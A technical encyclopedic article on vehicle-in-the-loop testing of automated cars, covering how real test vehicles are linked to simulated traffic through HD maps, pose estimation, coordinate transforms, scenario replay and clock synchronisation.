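# Vehicle-in-the-loop testing of automated cars with virtual traffic

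## What vehicle-in-the-loop testing is and where it came from

Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing places a complete physical car that can steer and brake by itself in surroundings that are partly or entirely simulated by a computer. Most often the car drives on an otherwise empty closed track, and the simulation supplies the other traffic. Engineers use the method for situations that would endanger people on a real road, and for traffic too dense to stage with real vehicles. Some researchers call it mixed-reality, augmented-reality or virtual-physical fusion testing.

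In one run, the test vehicle, a real car whose driving system is being tested, might drive itself down an empty, straight road at 40 km/h. A simulated car slightly ahead in the next lane changes lanes and ends up 15 m in front of it, travelling at 25 km/h. The gap is closing at about 4.2 m/s, so the two would meet in 3.6 seconds if neither changed speed. Engineers call that figure the time to collision (TTC). The test vehicle responds by braking, using its real brakes and tyres on real asphalt. If it brakes too late, it rolls through the empty patch of road where the simulated car would be, and the computer logs a crash.

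*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, in which a self-driving Lincoln entered a junction on a green light while a virtual car ran the red from the west. The Lincoln slowed down but still hit the virtual car, which caused no damage.

### The cycle, step by step

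Vehicle-in-the-loop testing differs from replaying a recording because the car's actions change what it meets next. Such a test is called closed-loop, and the effect occurs even without a real car. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a pure simulation of a cut-in from recorded traffic, with Apollo, an open-source driving program, controlling the simulated car. The gap at the cut-in was 7 m in the recording but about 36 m in the simulation, because Apollo detected the other car and adjusted its own speed.

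Drechsler, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop*, describe a simple loop with a real car, an electric Smart Fortwo with motors acting on the pedals and steering column.

Each turn of the loop starts with the car's pose, meaning its position and heading. Ordinary satellite positioning is too coarse for this, since an error of a metre is enough to put a wheel over the lane line, so test cars use correction signals. A receiver at a surveyed point compares its satellite position with its true one and transmits the difference. A nearby car has nearly the same error and can subtract it. On Audi's test field this improved the accuracy from about ±1 m to about ±1 cm, according to *Vehicle in the Loop (VIL)* (Bock, Maurer and Färber, 2007). An inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, maintains the estimate when satellite reception drops out. The Smart's positioning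 unit was accurate to ±2 cm and reported 100 times a second, so at 40 km/h the car travelled about 11 cm between reports.

The simulator then moves a digital copy of the car to the same pose. To do this, it also needs a digital copy of the road. Many test sites use an HD map, which records lanes, markings, signs and signals to within centimetres. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from Tongji University in Shanghai, uses one such map as the common frame for everything on its test site, real or virtual.

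Next, the virtual road users move, either along scripted paths or under the control of a traffic simulator. In the Smart's tests, a virtual pedestrian or cyclist set off along a fixed path when the car reached a set position. A traffic simulator, such as SUMO or VISSIM, moves each vehicle individually using rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes. The Tongji platform runs a simulator called TESSNG and feeds it the positions of the real vehicles so that the virtual traffic can respond to them.

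Both arrangements use a scenario, which describes the road, the conditions, the road users and how those road users behave over time. A scenario can be very short. Liu and colleagues define each case of their cut-in by two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed when the other car starts to move over. They leave out the test vehicle's own speed because a tester who treats the car as a black box cannot control that speed.

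An automated car's driving system is the set of sensors, software and controls that assists or replaces the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) distinguishes driver control assistance, under which the human stays responsible throughout, from automated driving systems, which can perform the entire driving task. A typical sensor set combines cameras with radar, which measures distance and speed by radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance by laser light. The Tongji test cars carry five lidars, two radars and eight cameras. These sensors cannot detect virtual cars, so engineers have to feed the virtual cars in somewhere in the system, a step known as injection.

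Most driving software has a perception stage that turns raw sensor data into an object list, a table of the surrounding road users with their positions, speeds and sizes. Drechsler and colleagues injected virtual traffic at the object list, which is an easy place to do it. They wrote the list straight from the simulation without running the perception stage, and included only road users within a 120-degree field of view and 100 m.

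From the object list the planning software works out what the car should do, and the control software turns the plan into pedal and steering commands. (Some newer systems replace the whole chain with a single neural network that goes from camera image to steering command.) The planner in the Smart's tests was a prototype with a simple braking rule. It took the distance $d$ to the nearest object in the lane, subtracted a safety margin of 6 m, divided by the closing speed, and compared the result with the time that braking would need:

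$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d - 6\ \text{m}}{v_{\text{closing}}}, \qquad t_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v}{a} + 0.5\ \text{s}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ is the available deceleration, and the system's reaction time is half a second. Braking starts once TTC falls below $t_{\text{brake}}$. At 40 km/h and the gentlest setting, 3 m/s², $t_{\text{brake}}$ is 4.2 seconds, so for a stationary virtual car the brakes should come on when the two cars' centres are about 53 m apart.

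The car then moves, the positioning unit measures its new pose, and the cycle repeats. This last step is the reason for using a real car. The Smart drifted sideways in ways that the simulated car never did, which Drechsler and colleagues attributed to factors their vehicle model left out, such as steering friction, the sideways slope of the road and imperfect wheel alignment.

### What is real and what is simulated

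ViL belongs to a family of methods that differ in how much of the real product they use. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) set out the usual order in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies. In model-in-the-loop testing, both the driving logic and the world around it are computational models. Software-in-the-loop testing connects the driving software to a simulated world, and hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts, typically the car's control computer on a laboratory bench. ViL uses the whole car, so testers no longer need to model its brakes and suspension mathematically.

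Definitions of vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) testing vary, so two papers that report "ViL results" can describe quite different experiments. The glossary entry in *Abbreviations*, from the driving-simulation standards body ASAM, requires only a real vehicle under test. UNECE's definition covers cars on both tracks and test beds. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for tests in which all the sensor data come from the simulator. It counts tests that blend virtual obstacles into real camera images separately, as mixed reality.

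The 2026 survey avoids this problem by dropping the label and classifying a test by six parts: the road scene, the other road users, perception, localisation (how the car gets its own position), actuation (steering, brakes, throttle and the resulting motion) and the control computer with its software. Each part can be real, simulated or a mixture. Four common kinds of test are classified this way below.

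| Part of the test | Pure simulation | ViL on a roller bench | ViL on a track | Track test with dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road scene | simulated | simulated | real track with a digital copy | real |
| Other road users | simulated | usually simulated | simulated, sometimes with real ones added | real dummies |
| Perception | simulated or skipped | real sensors with artificial signals, or simulated data | skipped, simulated, or real data with virtual objects added | real |
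| Localisation | simulated | simulated | real | real |
| Actuation | simulated | real car, simulated road resistance | real | real |
| Control computer | any computer | usually the car's own | the car's own or one outside it | the car's own |

A roller bench, or chassis dynamometer, holds the car in place while its wheels turn on drums. It needs little space and makes runs easy to repeat, and because the car stands still, engineers can set up equipment in front of its sensors. On the DrivingCube bench from the engineering company AVL, synthetic signals stimulate the car's radar and cameras directly. Older benches only allowed driving straight ahead, but newer ones let the wheels steer. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety* (2024) reports tests of a full-sized SUV in a virtual copy of a road on one of these newer benches, at the University of Tennessee. Because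 the car doesn't move, however, the simulation has to estimate air and rolling resistance, as Drechsler and colleagues point out, and an accelerometer fixed to the car's body can't measure braking.

A track removes that weakness, and researchers seem to prefer it. Among the survey's studies that try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, 28 used on-road ViL, 21 used mixed reality, and 4 used a ViL test bench. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it may well miss benches that carmakers run privately.

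Track testing with dummies is the older alternative to vehicle-in-the-loop testing, and Liu and colleagues did both at Mcity. For the dummy test, they used a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software, with a dummy car and a dummy child on low robot platforms that a real car can drive over without damage. The Tesla received no data from the testers and relied on its own sensors. It passed all ten cases, five with a car turning left across its path and five with a child stepping into the road away from any crossing. The team presented this small set of cases as a demonstration of the procedure.

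The Lincoln's test needed a town's worth of traffic, far more than anyone could stage with robots, so the other cars were virtual. The team also bypassed perception by giving the driving software the true position of every virtual car. The collision at the red light is therefore evidence about the Lincoln's decisions and braking, but not about whether its cameras and lidar would have detected the other car in time. The Tesla's much smaller test did examine detection.

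A single part of the test can be both real and simulated. The Tongji platform can send a driverless car with a soft foam body against the test vehicle while simulated traffic fills the other lanes. The control computer does not always sit in the car. Drechsler and colleagues ran the driving software on a computer beside the track and sent the Smart only pedal and steering commands over a wireless link. This still counts as ViL on a track under the table's categories, but it would not reveal a fault in the computer that a production car carries.

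### Emergency braking and the first laboratories

The method grew out of a problem with automatic emergency braking. The system should act late, because braking early overrides drivers who still have time to steer round the obstacle. Bock and colleagues wrote that braking is justifiable only in a very short slot immediately before the collision.

UNECE treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. A car approaching a stationary one at 80 km/h needs $v^2/2a$, about 49 m, to stop at that rate. At 9.81 m/s², roughly the most that tyres can deliver on dry asphalt, it needs about 25 m. The system has to act between those two points, which are about 1.1 seconds apart at that speed.

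Testing this with a real car as the target means driving at it and relying on a function that may be unreliable. The test is also hard to repeat exactly, because at 80 km/h a timing error of a tenth of a second shifts the car's position by more than 2 m. The tools that Bock and colleagues listed in 2007 each met part of the need. Driving simulators, even elaborate moving ones, reproduce a car's dynamics imperfectly. Traffic-flow simulations included no real car, and test cars ran into substitutes such as foam cubes.

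By 2005 the Dutch research organisation TNO was using a laboratory it called VEHIL, short for vehicle hardware-in-the-loop. *From Code to Road* (2026) credits Gietelink and colleagues with using it to test driver assistance functions and diagnose their faults. The car under test stood on a roller bench with its wheels turning at road speed. Wheeled robots controlled by a simulation moved around the car and stood in for other vehicles.

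The robots reproduced only the motion of other vehicles relative to the test car. If the car was supposed to be doing 100 km/h behind a lorry doing 80, the robot rolled towards the stationary car at 20 km/h. The car's radar received a real echo from a solid object, at the right distance and with the right closing speed, so a motorway emergency could be tested in a hall. The robots kept their position to within about 2 cm, which made runs repeatable.

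The robots could not go faster than 50 km/h, which ruled out some of the most interesting cases. To reproduce an approach to a stationary car at 80 km/h, a robot would have had to drive towards the test car at 80 km/h. Turns were also difficult, because when a car turns, everything ahead of it moves sideways relative to the car at a speed equal to the rate of turn times the distance. At 20 degrees per second, an ordinary rate for a turn at a junction, an object 40 m away moves sideways at 50 km/h, already the robots' top speed.

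VEHIL was nearly the reverse of a modern track test. The other road users and the car's perception of them were physical, while the car's journey along the road was simulated. In 2007 Audi and the Technical University of Munich moved the idea onto a track, where the car drove for real, the traffic was virtual, and the simulation had to follow the car's position.

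## Putting the real car and the virtual traffic on the same map

A simulator can follow a real car only if both measure position from the same origin and along the same axes. A digital map of the test road provides this shared coordinate system. If the map or the car's position on it is wrong, every virtual road user shifts relative to the real road. A virtual car that should be passing in the next lane can then end up in the test vehicle's lane.

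### What the map holds and how people make it

An HD map of a track gives the edges of each lane as a series of points, along with the lane's direction of travel and the lanes it leads into at the next junction. An ordinary navigation map distinguishes roads but not the lanes within them, so a car could not use it to change lanes.

The most accurate maps come from survey vehicles that scan the road while recording their own position. *PG-Based Vehicle-In-the-Loop Simulation for System Development and Consistency Validation* (Son, Ha and colleagues, 2022) uses such a map of K-City, a South Korean test site for automated cars. The country's national mapping agency provides the map.

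University groups often begin with OpenStreetMap, a free map drawn by volunteers. Thomas, Gedela and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing a Digital Twin of a Physical Testbed*, exported about 1 km² of it around their proving ground. The export contained no heights, so they added elevation data from the US Geological Survey. Importing that data reset the map's origin, and other programs placed the site far from its expected position until the team fixed the origin at a known latitude and longitude. The team also scanned the site in three dimensions with a lidar-equipped Lincoln and aligned the scan with the road edges partly by eye.

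The team then compared its work with a lidar scan of the real site. On average, points on the surface built from the lidar data lay 0.18 m from the nearest point in the real scan. For the finished map in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the average was 1.08 m. Both figures include trees and buildings as well as the road, and the team attributed the larger one to vegetation, surface detail and the placement of objects, so the error in the lanes may be much less than a metre. However, a map displaced as a whole by a metre would still score well, because the comparison first aligns the two scans as closely as possible.

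The source of such errors is hard to find afterwards. In *A dataset for benchmarking vision-based localization at intersections* (2018), a car with correction-based satellite positioning appeared on OpenStreetMap to be driving on kerbs and through private land, and there was no clear way to tell whether the map or the satellite track was wrong. On a closed track, engineers can find out by parking the car on a surveyed point.

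OpenDRIVE, which ASAM maintains, is a common format for road maps that simulators can load. An OpenDRIVE file describes each road by a reference line made of straight pieces, arcs and spirals, and attaches the lanes to it by their widths. The coordinates of any point on the road are its distance $s$ along the reference line and its sideways offset $t$ from it. Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception*, convert OpenStreetMap data into an OpenDRIVE file of their test track in Greece and load it into CARLA.

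OpenSCENARIO, another ASAM format, specifies which road users take part in a scenario, where they start, what they do and what triggers their actions. *Modular2Simple* (2026) describes it as widely used. An OpenSCENARIO file refers to a separate road file, so engineers can try the same cut-in on another track by swapping the road file, provided the lanes there allow it.

Traffic lights belong to both formats, since the post stays in place while the colour changes. *Vehicle-in-the-Loop in Global Coordinates for Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Park, Chung and Lee, 2020) divides the contents of its virtual world into buildings and lane markings, which never change; vehicles and pedestrians, which change their pose; and lights, which change only their colour. If the track has real lights, the virtual ones have to agree with them. The University of Michigan's patent *Simulated vehicle traffic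 for autonomous vehicles* describes sending the state of the real lights to the simulation, which sets the virtual lights to match.

### From a satellite fix to a pose

A satellite receiver reports the latitude, longitude and height of its antenna. The simulator needs the position of the car in metres on the map, and the direction it faces. The first step is to flatten the globe. On a site a few kilometres across, a simple conversion is good enough:

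$$x = (R_E + h)\cos\varphi\,(\lambda-\lambda_0), \qquad y = (R_N + h)(\varphi-\varphi_0)$$

Here $\varphi$, $\lambda$ and $h$ are the measured latitude, longitude and height, with the angles in radians, and $\varphi_0$ and $\lambda_0$ are the latitude and longitude of the map's origin. $R_E$ and $R_N$ are the Earth's radii of curvature in the east–west and north–south directions. The $x$ axis points east and the $y$ axis north. One ten-millionth of a degree of latitude is about 1.1 cm on the ground, so the software has to keep at least seven decimal places of a degree. Park and colleagues use this conversion but print it without the cosine. The printed formula would stretch east–west distances by about a quarter at Korean latitudes.

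Son and colleagues instead convert to UTM, a standard grid that divides the world into 60 north–south strips and flattens each one. UTM grid lines point exactly north only along the middle of a strip. Seoul lies about 2° of longitude from the middle of its strip, so grid north and true north differ there by about 1.2°. An engineer who uses a true-north heading on the grid without correcting it rotates the whole virtual world by that angle.

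The next correction accounts for the antenna's position on each car. A car's camera or radar measures distance from its own mounting point to whatever part of the other car it detects, usually the rear end. Son and colleagues therefore add the offset from the car's antenna to its sensor, and from the other car's antenna to the detected point. When they calculated distances from the antenna positions alone, the results differed from the real sensor's measurements by enough to affect how the car drove.

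The car's heading has to be measured separately. A single antenna gives it only while the car is moving, from the direction of travel, but two antennas also give it at a standstill, from the line between them. *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a car at Ohio State University fitted with a two-antenna unit. Placing the antennas farther apart makes the heading more accurate. When they are 1 m apart, an error of 1 cm in their relative position turns the heading by about 0.6°.

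Satellite receivers also update less often than the simulator, so the software has to estimate the car's pose between updates.

### Placing a virtual car in front of the real one

The simulator holds every virtual road user in map coordinates, but the test vehicle's planner usually works with distances ahead and to the side. To convert one into the other, the software subtracts the test vehicle's position $p_{\text{ego}}$ and rotates the result by its heading $\psi$ (measured anticlockwise from the $x$ axis, unlike a compass bearing):

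$$p_{\text{car}} = R(-\psi)\,(p_{\text{virtual}} - p_{\text{ego}}), \qquad R(-\psi)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\psi & \sin\psi\\ -\sin\psi & \cos\psi\end{pmatrix}$$

The first number in $p_{\text{car}}$ is the distance ahead, and the second is the distance to the left. Suppose the test vehicle is at (100, 200) with a heading of 30°, and a virtual car is at (151.96, 230). The difference is (51.96, 30), and the rotation turns it into (60, 0), so the virtual car is 60 m straight ahead.

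Now let the positioning unit report 30.5° instead of 30°. The same calculation gives (60, −0.52). The virtual car has moved half a metre to the right, although neither car has changed its place on the map. The shift is the distance times the sine of the heading error, so it grows with distance:

| Heading error | Shift at 20 m | Shift at 60 m | Shift at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.03 m | 0.10 m | 0.17 m |
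| 0.5° | 0.17 m | 0.52 m | 0.87 m |
| 1° | 0.35 m | 1.05 m | 1.75 m |

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. With an error of 0.5°, it stays inside its lane at 60 m and touches the line at 100 m. With an error of 1°, it is partly over the line at 60 m, and at 100 m half of the car is in the wrong lane. But drivers rarely keep to the exact middle, and a virtual car already 0.4 m off centre would cross the line at 60 m with an error of 0.5°. An emergency-braking test could then record a false alarm for a car that was meant to pass in the next lane.

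Whether the shift matters depends on where the driving software gets its lane positions. If it takes them from the HD map and uses the same wrong heading, the lanes and the virtual cars turn together, and each virtual car stays in its lane. If a camera detects the real painted lines, the virtual car shifts relative to them. A test that mixes real perception with virtual objects therefore needs a more accurate heading than one that replaces all of the car's sensor data.

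Research on a related problem, drawing maps from a car's sensor data with neural networks, supports the geometry. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) tests such networks after deliberately corrupting the car's recorded pose in the training data. When the corruption included the heading, the map error grew almost in proportion to the distance from the car. Position errors alone did considerably less damage. *D2HDMap* (2026) trains its map-drawing network with both position and heading errors because a wrong heading can badly misalign distant parts of the map.

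Position errors shift everything by the same amount, near or far. Bolovinou and colleagues simulated cars that share their detections by radio, and added random errors of up to 2 m to the cars' positions. With small errors, the system found more of the occupied space when more cars cooperated. At 2 m, most of this advantage was gone, and the position error mattered more than darkness or rain. Correction signals keep the error a hundred times smaller than that, so the result mainly shows what can happen without them.

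On a straight road with good positioning, the whole chain from satellite fix to virtual object can work well. Park and colleagues drove a Hyundai Genesis at 10 m/s towards a stationary target, five times with a real one and five times with a virtual one. The car stopped on average 2.46 m short of the real target and 2.38 m short of the virtual one. The 8 cm difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, which reached 1.24 m with the real target and 0.63 m with the virtual one. Five runs of each are too few to show that the two agree to within centimetres. The runs are also a weak test of heading accuracy, because a heading error hardly changes the distance to an object straight ahead.

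### When the satellite signal drops

Trees, bridges and buildings can block satellite signals, and the radio link that carries the corrections can fail separately. If only the corrections stop, the position error grows from centimetres to about a metre. If the satellite signals are lost too, the inertial unit continues the track by adding up measured accelerations and rotations, so its small errors accumulate. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts the estimated position by half a metre after 10 seconds, or 111 m of driving at 40 km/h, and by 2 m after 20 seconds.

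Regaining the signal can do more harm than losing it. If the estimate has drifted half a metre sideways and is corrected in a single update lasting a hundredth of a second, every virtual car jumps half a metre sideways. Software that derives speed from successive positions would then compute a sideways speed of 50 m/s. The formula Son and colleagues use to fill in the pose between reports avoids such jumps because each step removes only part of the difference between the estimate and the latest measurement.

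A car can also find its position without satellites by matching what its sensors detect against a map. *Semantic Image Alignment for Vehicle Localization* (2021) does this with camera images and an HD map. The sideways error stayed below 25 cm throughout and below 10 cm nearly 80% of the time. The error along the road was larger, but under 50 cm almost everywhere. A sideways error of 25 cm would be small enough for many tests in which the virtual cars keep to their lanes.

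This fallback needs landmarks to match. Automated cars in cities mostly find their position by comparing lidar scans with a stored map of nearby buildings and trees, and *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration* (2023), also from Ohio State University, points out that a proving ground cannot recreate those surroundings. The Ohio State method disconnects the car's sensors and feeds the car simulated data, while the satellite receiver tracks where the car really is. The simulated city contains all the landmarks the software needs, but tracking the car's real position still depends on satellites, as does the boundary check that stops the car when it leaves the test area. If the receiver loses its fix during such a run, the sensible response is to stop the car.

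### Rebuilding a recorded drive or crash

A shared map also lets engineers recreate events from public roads on a track. Son and colleagues recreated a drive they had recorded themselves, in which an automated Hyundai Kona followed a Hyundai Sonata along 320 m of winding road at the K-City proving ground, and the Sonata braked hard at the end of the last bend. They then replaced the Sonata with a virtual copy, and the Kona repeated the drive on a different part of the proving ground.

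Engineers first extract each road user's trajectory, meaning its position, heading and speed over time. This was easy for the Sonata because it carried its own satellite receiver. Usually the only record comes from one car's sensors, so engineers have to run the transform backwards, rotating each detection by the recording car's heading and adding the car's position. Any heading error in the recording becomes a sideways error in the rebuilt traffic.

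This is one reason to fit the trajectories to the lanes of the original road. In OpenDRIVE coordinates, a car that keeps to its lane should have a nearly constant offset $t$. If all the distant cars drift to the right together, the cause is more likely a recording error than the drivers' steering. Engineers also have to fill in the gaps between measurements, which Son and colleagues did with a smooth curve through the recorded points.

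The next step moves the scene to the track. If the original road starts at point $A$ and the track section at point $B$, and the track points in a direction $\Delta\psi$ away from the original road, each recorded position becomes

$$p_{\text{track}} = R(\Delta\psi)\,(p_{\text{recorded}} - A) + B$$

Software can also leave the recorded traffic where it was and move the test vehicle's pose onto the original road, as Son and colleagues do. But their published equations shift the position and heading separately and never rotate the car's displacement, so they work only if the test vehicle starts out facing the same way as the virtual road. If it started 20° off, its virtual copy would point along the road but move off it at a 20° angle.

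Finally, each virtual road user needs a trigger, a condition that sets it moving, such as the test vehicle's position in the tests of Drechsler and colleagues. A position trigger is sensitive to the car's speed. For example, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h needs 2.9 seconds to cover the 4 m to the car's path. A car doing 40 km/h travels 32 m in that time, so the trigger belongs 32 m before the crossing point. If the car does 36 km/h instead, it takes 3.2 seconds, and the pedestrian walks almost half a metre further. A trigger based on the car's predicted time of arrival would remove most of that difference.

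The Kona's automatic brake came on at about the same moment as in the original drives, both in five runs of the drive behind the self-driving Sonata and in five runs of a second drive, in which a person drove the Sonata at 30–40 km/h. The strongest braking differed from the original by an average of 6% in one drive and 3% in the other. The comparison favoured the method, since the team had modelled the virtual sensor's noise on data from real drives with the same two cars.

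Crashes are harder, because usually nobody has recorded the trajectories. *TRACE* (2026) combines accident reports with road-network data to produce scenarios for CARLA. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) rebuilds crashes from written reports, including one in which a driver fell asleep and her car drifted across the centre line towards an oncoming car. The rebuilt scenes matched the reports in road layout, lanes, weather, vehicle placement and how the cars collided.

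Many different trajectories fit the summary of the Chevrolet crash equally well, because it gives no speeds and no drift angle. The pipeline therefore generates 2,000 random variants of each crash that keep its basic geometry. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) distinguishes four levels of detail in a scenario: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A crash report is close to the functional level, which describes the scenario in words. A track run has to be concrete, with a value for every parameter, so filling in the values missing from the report means partly inventing the crash.

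### Where the track and the map disagree

Rotating and translating a scene does not change its shape, so if the original road curves with a radius of 70 m and the track with a radius of 200 m, the recorded traffic will run off the track's lanes. Son and colleagues avoided this by finding an area of the proving ground large enough for a virtual road with exactly the original shape, including its three bends of 70, 80 and 70 m radius.

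The alternative is to keep each car's distance along the road and its offset from the reference line, and redraw the scene on the track's own lanes. This keeps the cars in their lanes but changes the cornering forces and viewing angles. At 40 km/h, a car needs a sideways acceleration of about 1.8 m/s² on the 70 m bend but only 0.6 m/s² on the 200 m bend, where the tyres have much more grip left for braking. A car 60 m ahead along the lane appears about 25° to the side on the tighter bend and about 9° on the gentler one, so a narrow forward radar might detect it only on the gentler bend. A result from the 200 m bend is therefore weak evidence about the original one, even if every gap and speed matches.

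On open asphalt, engineers can lay out a virtual road of any shape. In *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration*, the real car and its virtual copy start at matching points with the same orientation, and the copy then follows the real car's movements through a virtual town. Where the asphalt ends, the designers add a virtual roundabout that turns the car back towards the open space. Chen and colleagues report that the real and virtual paths overlapped perfectly when a person drove the car, but they give no figure for the error.

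The method also lets two real participants in different places meet virtually. A pedestrian with a phone walks in one empty area, the car drives in another, and a separate transform for each puts them at the same virtual crossing. The pedestrian's position is likely to be the less accurate of the two, because an ordinary phone's position can be several metres out.

All of this works only if the car does not sense the real road surface. If its camera stays connected, it detects a car park with no lanes instead of the virtual junction. Flat asphalt also does not reproduce the slope or worn surface of a real junction.

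A virtual wall on a clear track causes a different contradiction. If the car's real lidar is running, its beams pass through the wall's position and return echoes from beyond it, so the software normally treats the space as free. The simulation then has to remove those echoes as well as add new ones. The wall should also hide whatever is behind it. Drechsler and colleagues removed objects outside the simulated sensor's field of view, but their rule does not check whether one object blocks another. A child stepping out from behind a virtual wall would therefore be in the object list from the start, and the car would know about the child before a real sensor could detect them. Bolovinou and colleagues model the buildings and terrain of their real site partly to reproduce its sightlines.

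The opposite error can damage the car. Suppose the track has a real kerb that the map lacks. Virtual cars drive over it, and the test vehicle's planner, which relies on the map, treats the strip beyond it as free road. If a virtual car cuts in, the test vehicle may swerve into the kerb at speed. Real lidar might detect the kerb in time, but in a set-up that replaces all the sensor data, the car would not detect it. Scanning the site again before testing is an easy precaution, and Cui and colleagues regularly update their reconstruction of the Tongji site. Their roadside sensors also track cars that carry no equipment of their own, and the digital copies stay within 10 cm of the real cars. This puts moving obstacles on the map, but a new kerb would not appear until the next update.

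### Replay and reaction

The virtual Sonata replayed its recorded path regardless of what the Kona did. This is usually reasonable for a car in front, because drivers seldom change their speed in response to someone following at a normal distance. If a software update made the Kona keep a longer gap, for example, the recording of the Sonata would still be believable.

Replay fails for road users who would have responded to the test vehicle, and it makes a more cautious vehicle look worse. For example, a recording might show a car braking to a halt and the car behind it stopping with 4 m to spare. On the track, the test vehicle takes the place of the lead car, brakes earlier and stops 10 m short of where that car stopped. The recorded follower still drives to its original stopping point, which now overlaps the test vehicle by 6 m, and the computer logs a rear-end collision that a real driver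 would almost certainly have avoided.

The error can also make a test too easy. In the Apollo cut-in, where the gap grew from 7 m to about 36 m, the other car still changed lanes on schedule, but the cut-in was no longer dangerous. A pass in such a run shows that Apollo avoided the situation, which may be to its credit, but not how it would have handled a 7 m gap.

A trigger partly fixes this by making the virtual road user wait for the test vehicle before setting off. After that, the road user replays a fixed path without reacting to the car, so a pedestrian will walk into the side of a car that has already stopped across the crossing.

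In a reactive reconstruction, the recording supplies only the starting positions, the speeds and perhaps each driver's intention, such as merging into the left lane before the exit. A behaviour model determines how the vehicles move from there. Park and colleagues suggest Gipps' model, which sets a driver's speed according to the car in front, together with a rule for changing lanes. The follower in the example would then brake when the test vehicle braked. However, the run may no longer contain the event that made the recording interesting, because a virtual driver may yield instead of cutting in.

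Replaying the recorded traffic is the more faithful choice as long as the test vehicle stays within a metre or so of the original car's path and close to its timing, because the replay contains what people really did. Engineers can log the deviation and disregard whatever happens after it passes a limit they set beforehand. Beyond that limit, only a reactive version makes sense. Engineers can check a reactive version first by replacing the test vehicle with the original car's recorded path and letting the virtual drivers respond to it. If the virtual drivers do not roughly repeat the recorded drive, there is little reason to trust their responses to a different car.

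## Keeping the car and the simulation in step

The simulator and the test vehicle each need current positions from the other, but the positions they receive are always slightly out of date because measuring, sending and processing them takes time.

The car and the simulation are synchronised when their clocks agree, their update rates are compatible, and engineers know the latency between them. Latency is the delay between an event in one and its arrival in the other. It does not have to be zero, because software can correct for a steady delay that engineers have measured. A steady delay of 0.1 seconds therefore usually does less harm than one that varies unpredictably between 0.02 and 0.1 seconds.

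### Making the clocks agree

Every computer keeps time with its own quartz crystal, and a crystal that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 ms in an hour. Ordinary computers correct this with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), an exchange of messages with a time server. Ard, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic*, used it at Clemson University to link a Mazda and a Nissan Leaf to virtual traffic. The car's computer sends a request at $t_0$ by its own clock. The server receives it at $t_1$ and replies at $t_2$ by the server's clock, and the reply reaches the car at $t_3$. The clock offset and the travel time there and back are then

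$$t_{\text{offset}} = \frac{(t_1-t_0)-(t_3-t_2)}{2}, \qquad \Delta t = (t_3-t_0)-(t_2-t_1)$$

If the four times are 0, 105, 107 and 12 ms, the server's clock is 100 ms ahead and the two messages spent a total of 10 ms travelling. The formula assumes that both directions take equally long. If the clock were still 100 ms ahead but the request took 8 ms and the reply 2 ms, the formula would give an offset of 103 ms, an error of half the difference between the two travel times.

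Cui and colleagues list the timing accuracy of the methods available on the Tongji platform. The last column gives the distance a car travels in that time at 20 m/s.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Time Protocol | messages over an ordinary network | 10 ms | 20 cm |
| Precision Time Protocol | similar messages, normally time-stamped by the network hardware | 50 ns | 0.001 mm |
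| Satellite time | each computer takes the time from a satellite receiver | 10 ns | 0.0002 mm |

In fast tests, network time can cause a position error of 20 cm, ten times the error of a good positioning unit, so a more accurate time source is useful. Satellite time adds little expense because the car already carries a receiver. Clocks more accurate than satellite time would not help, because the remaining delays in the loop are tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

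Some teams measure those delays without synchronizing any clocks. Liu and Feng (2019), in *Development of an Augmented Reality Environment for Connected and Automated Vehicle Testing*, sent messages about virtual cars by radio from the simulation computer at Mcity and back, and timed both the sending and the return on that computer. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a simpler check, in which a cyclist on a test bench raised an arm and the team counted the video frames until the cyclist's virtual figure did the same. At 60 frames a second, that method can resolve delays to about 17 ms.

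### Where the delay comes from

Engineers draw up a latency budget, which lists every stage in the loop and the time it takes. The first stage is positioning. The positioning unit in the Smart tested by Drechsler and colleagues produced a reading every 10 ms, but many platforms pass the pose on less often. The platform in *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (Quan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sends it every 100 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m.

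The uplink carries the car's pose to the simulator. On Quan and colleagues' platform this takes 10–45 ms, over a radio link between a unit in the car and one at the roadside. The Autopian's *How Michigan’s State-Of-The-Art Facility Lets You Test Real Autonomous Car Remotely* reports a claimed latency of about 9 ms for the newer 5G link at Mcity. Delays also vary from message to message, and this variation, called jitter, causes problems that the average delay doesn't show. In *Seeing What the Vehicle Sees* (2026), a small robot vehicle's state took 29.6 ms on average to reach a virtual-reality display, with a standard deviation of 12.9 ms.

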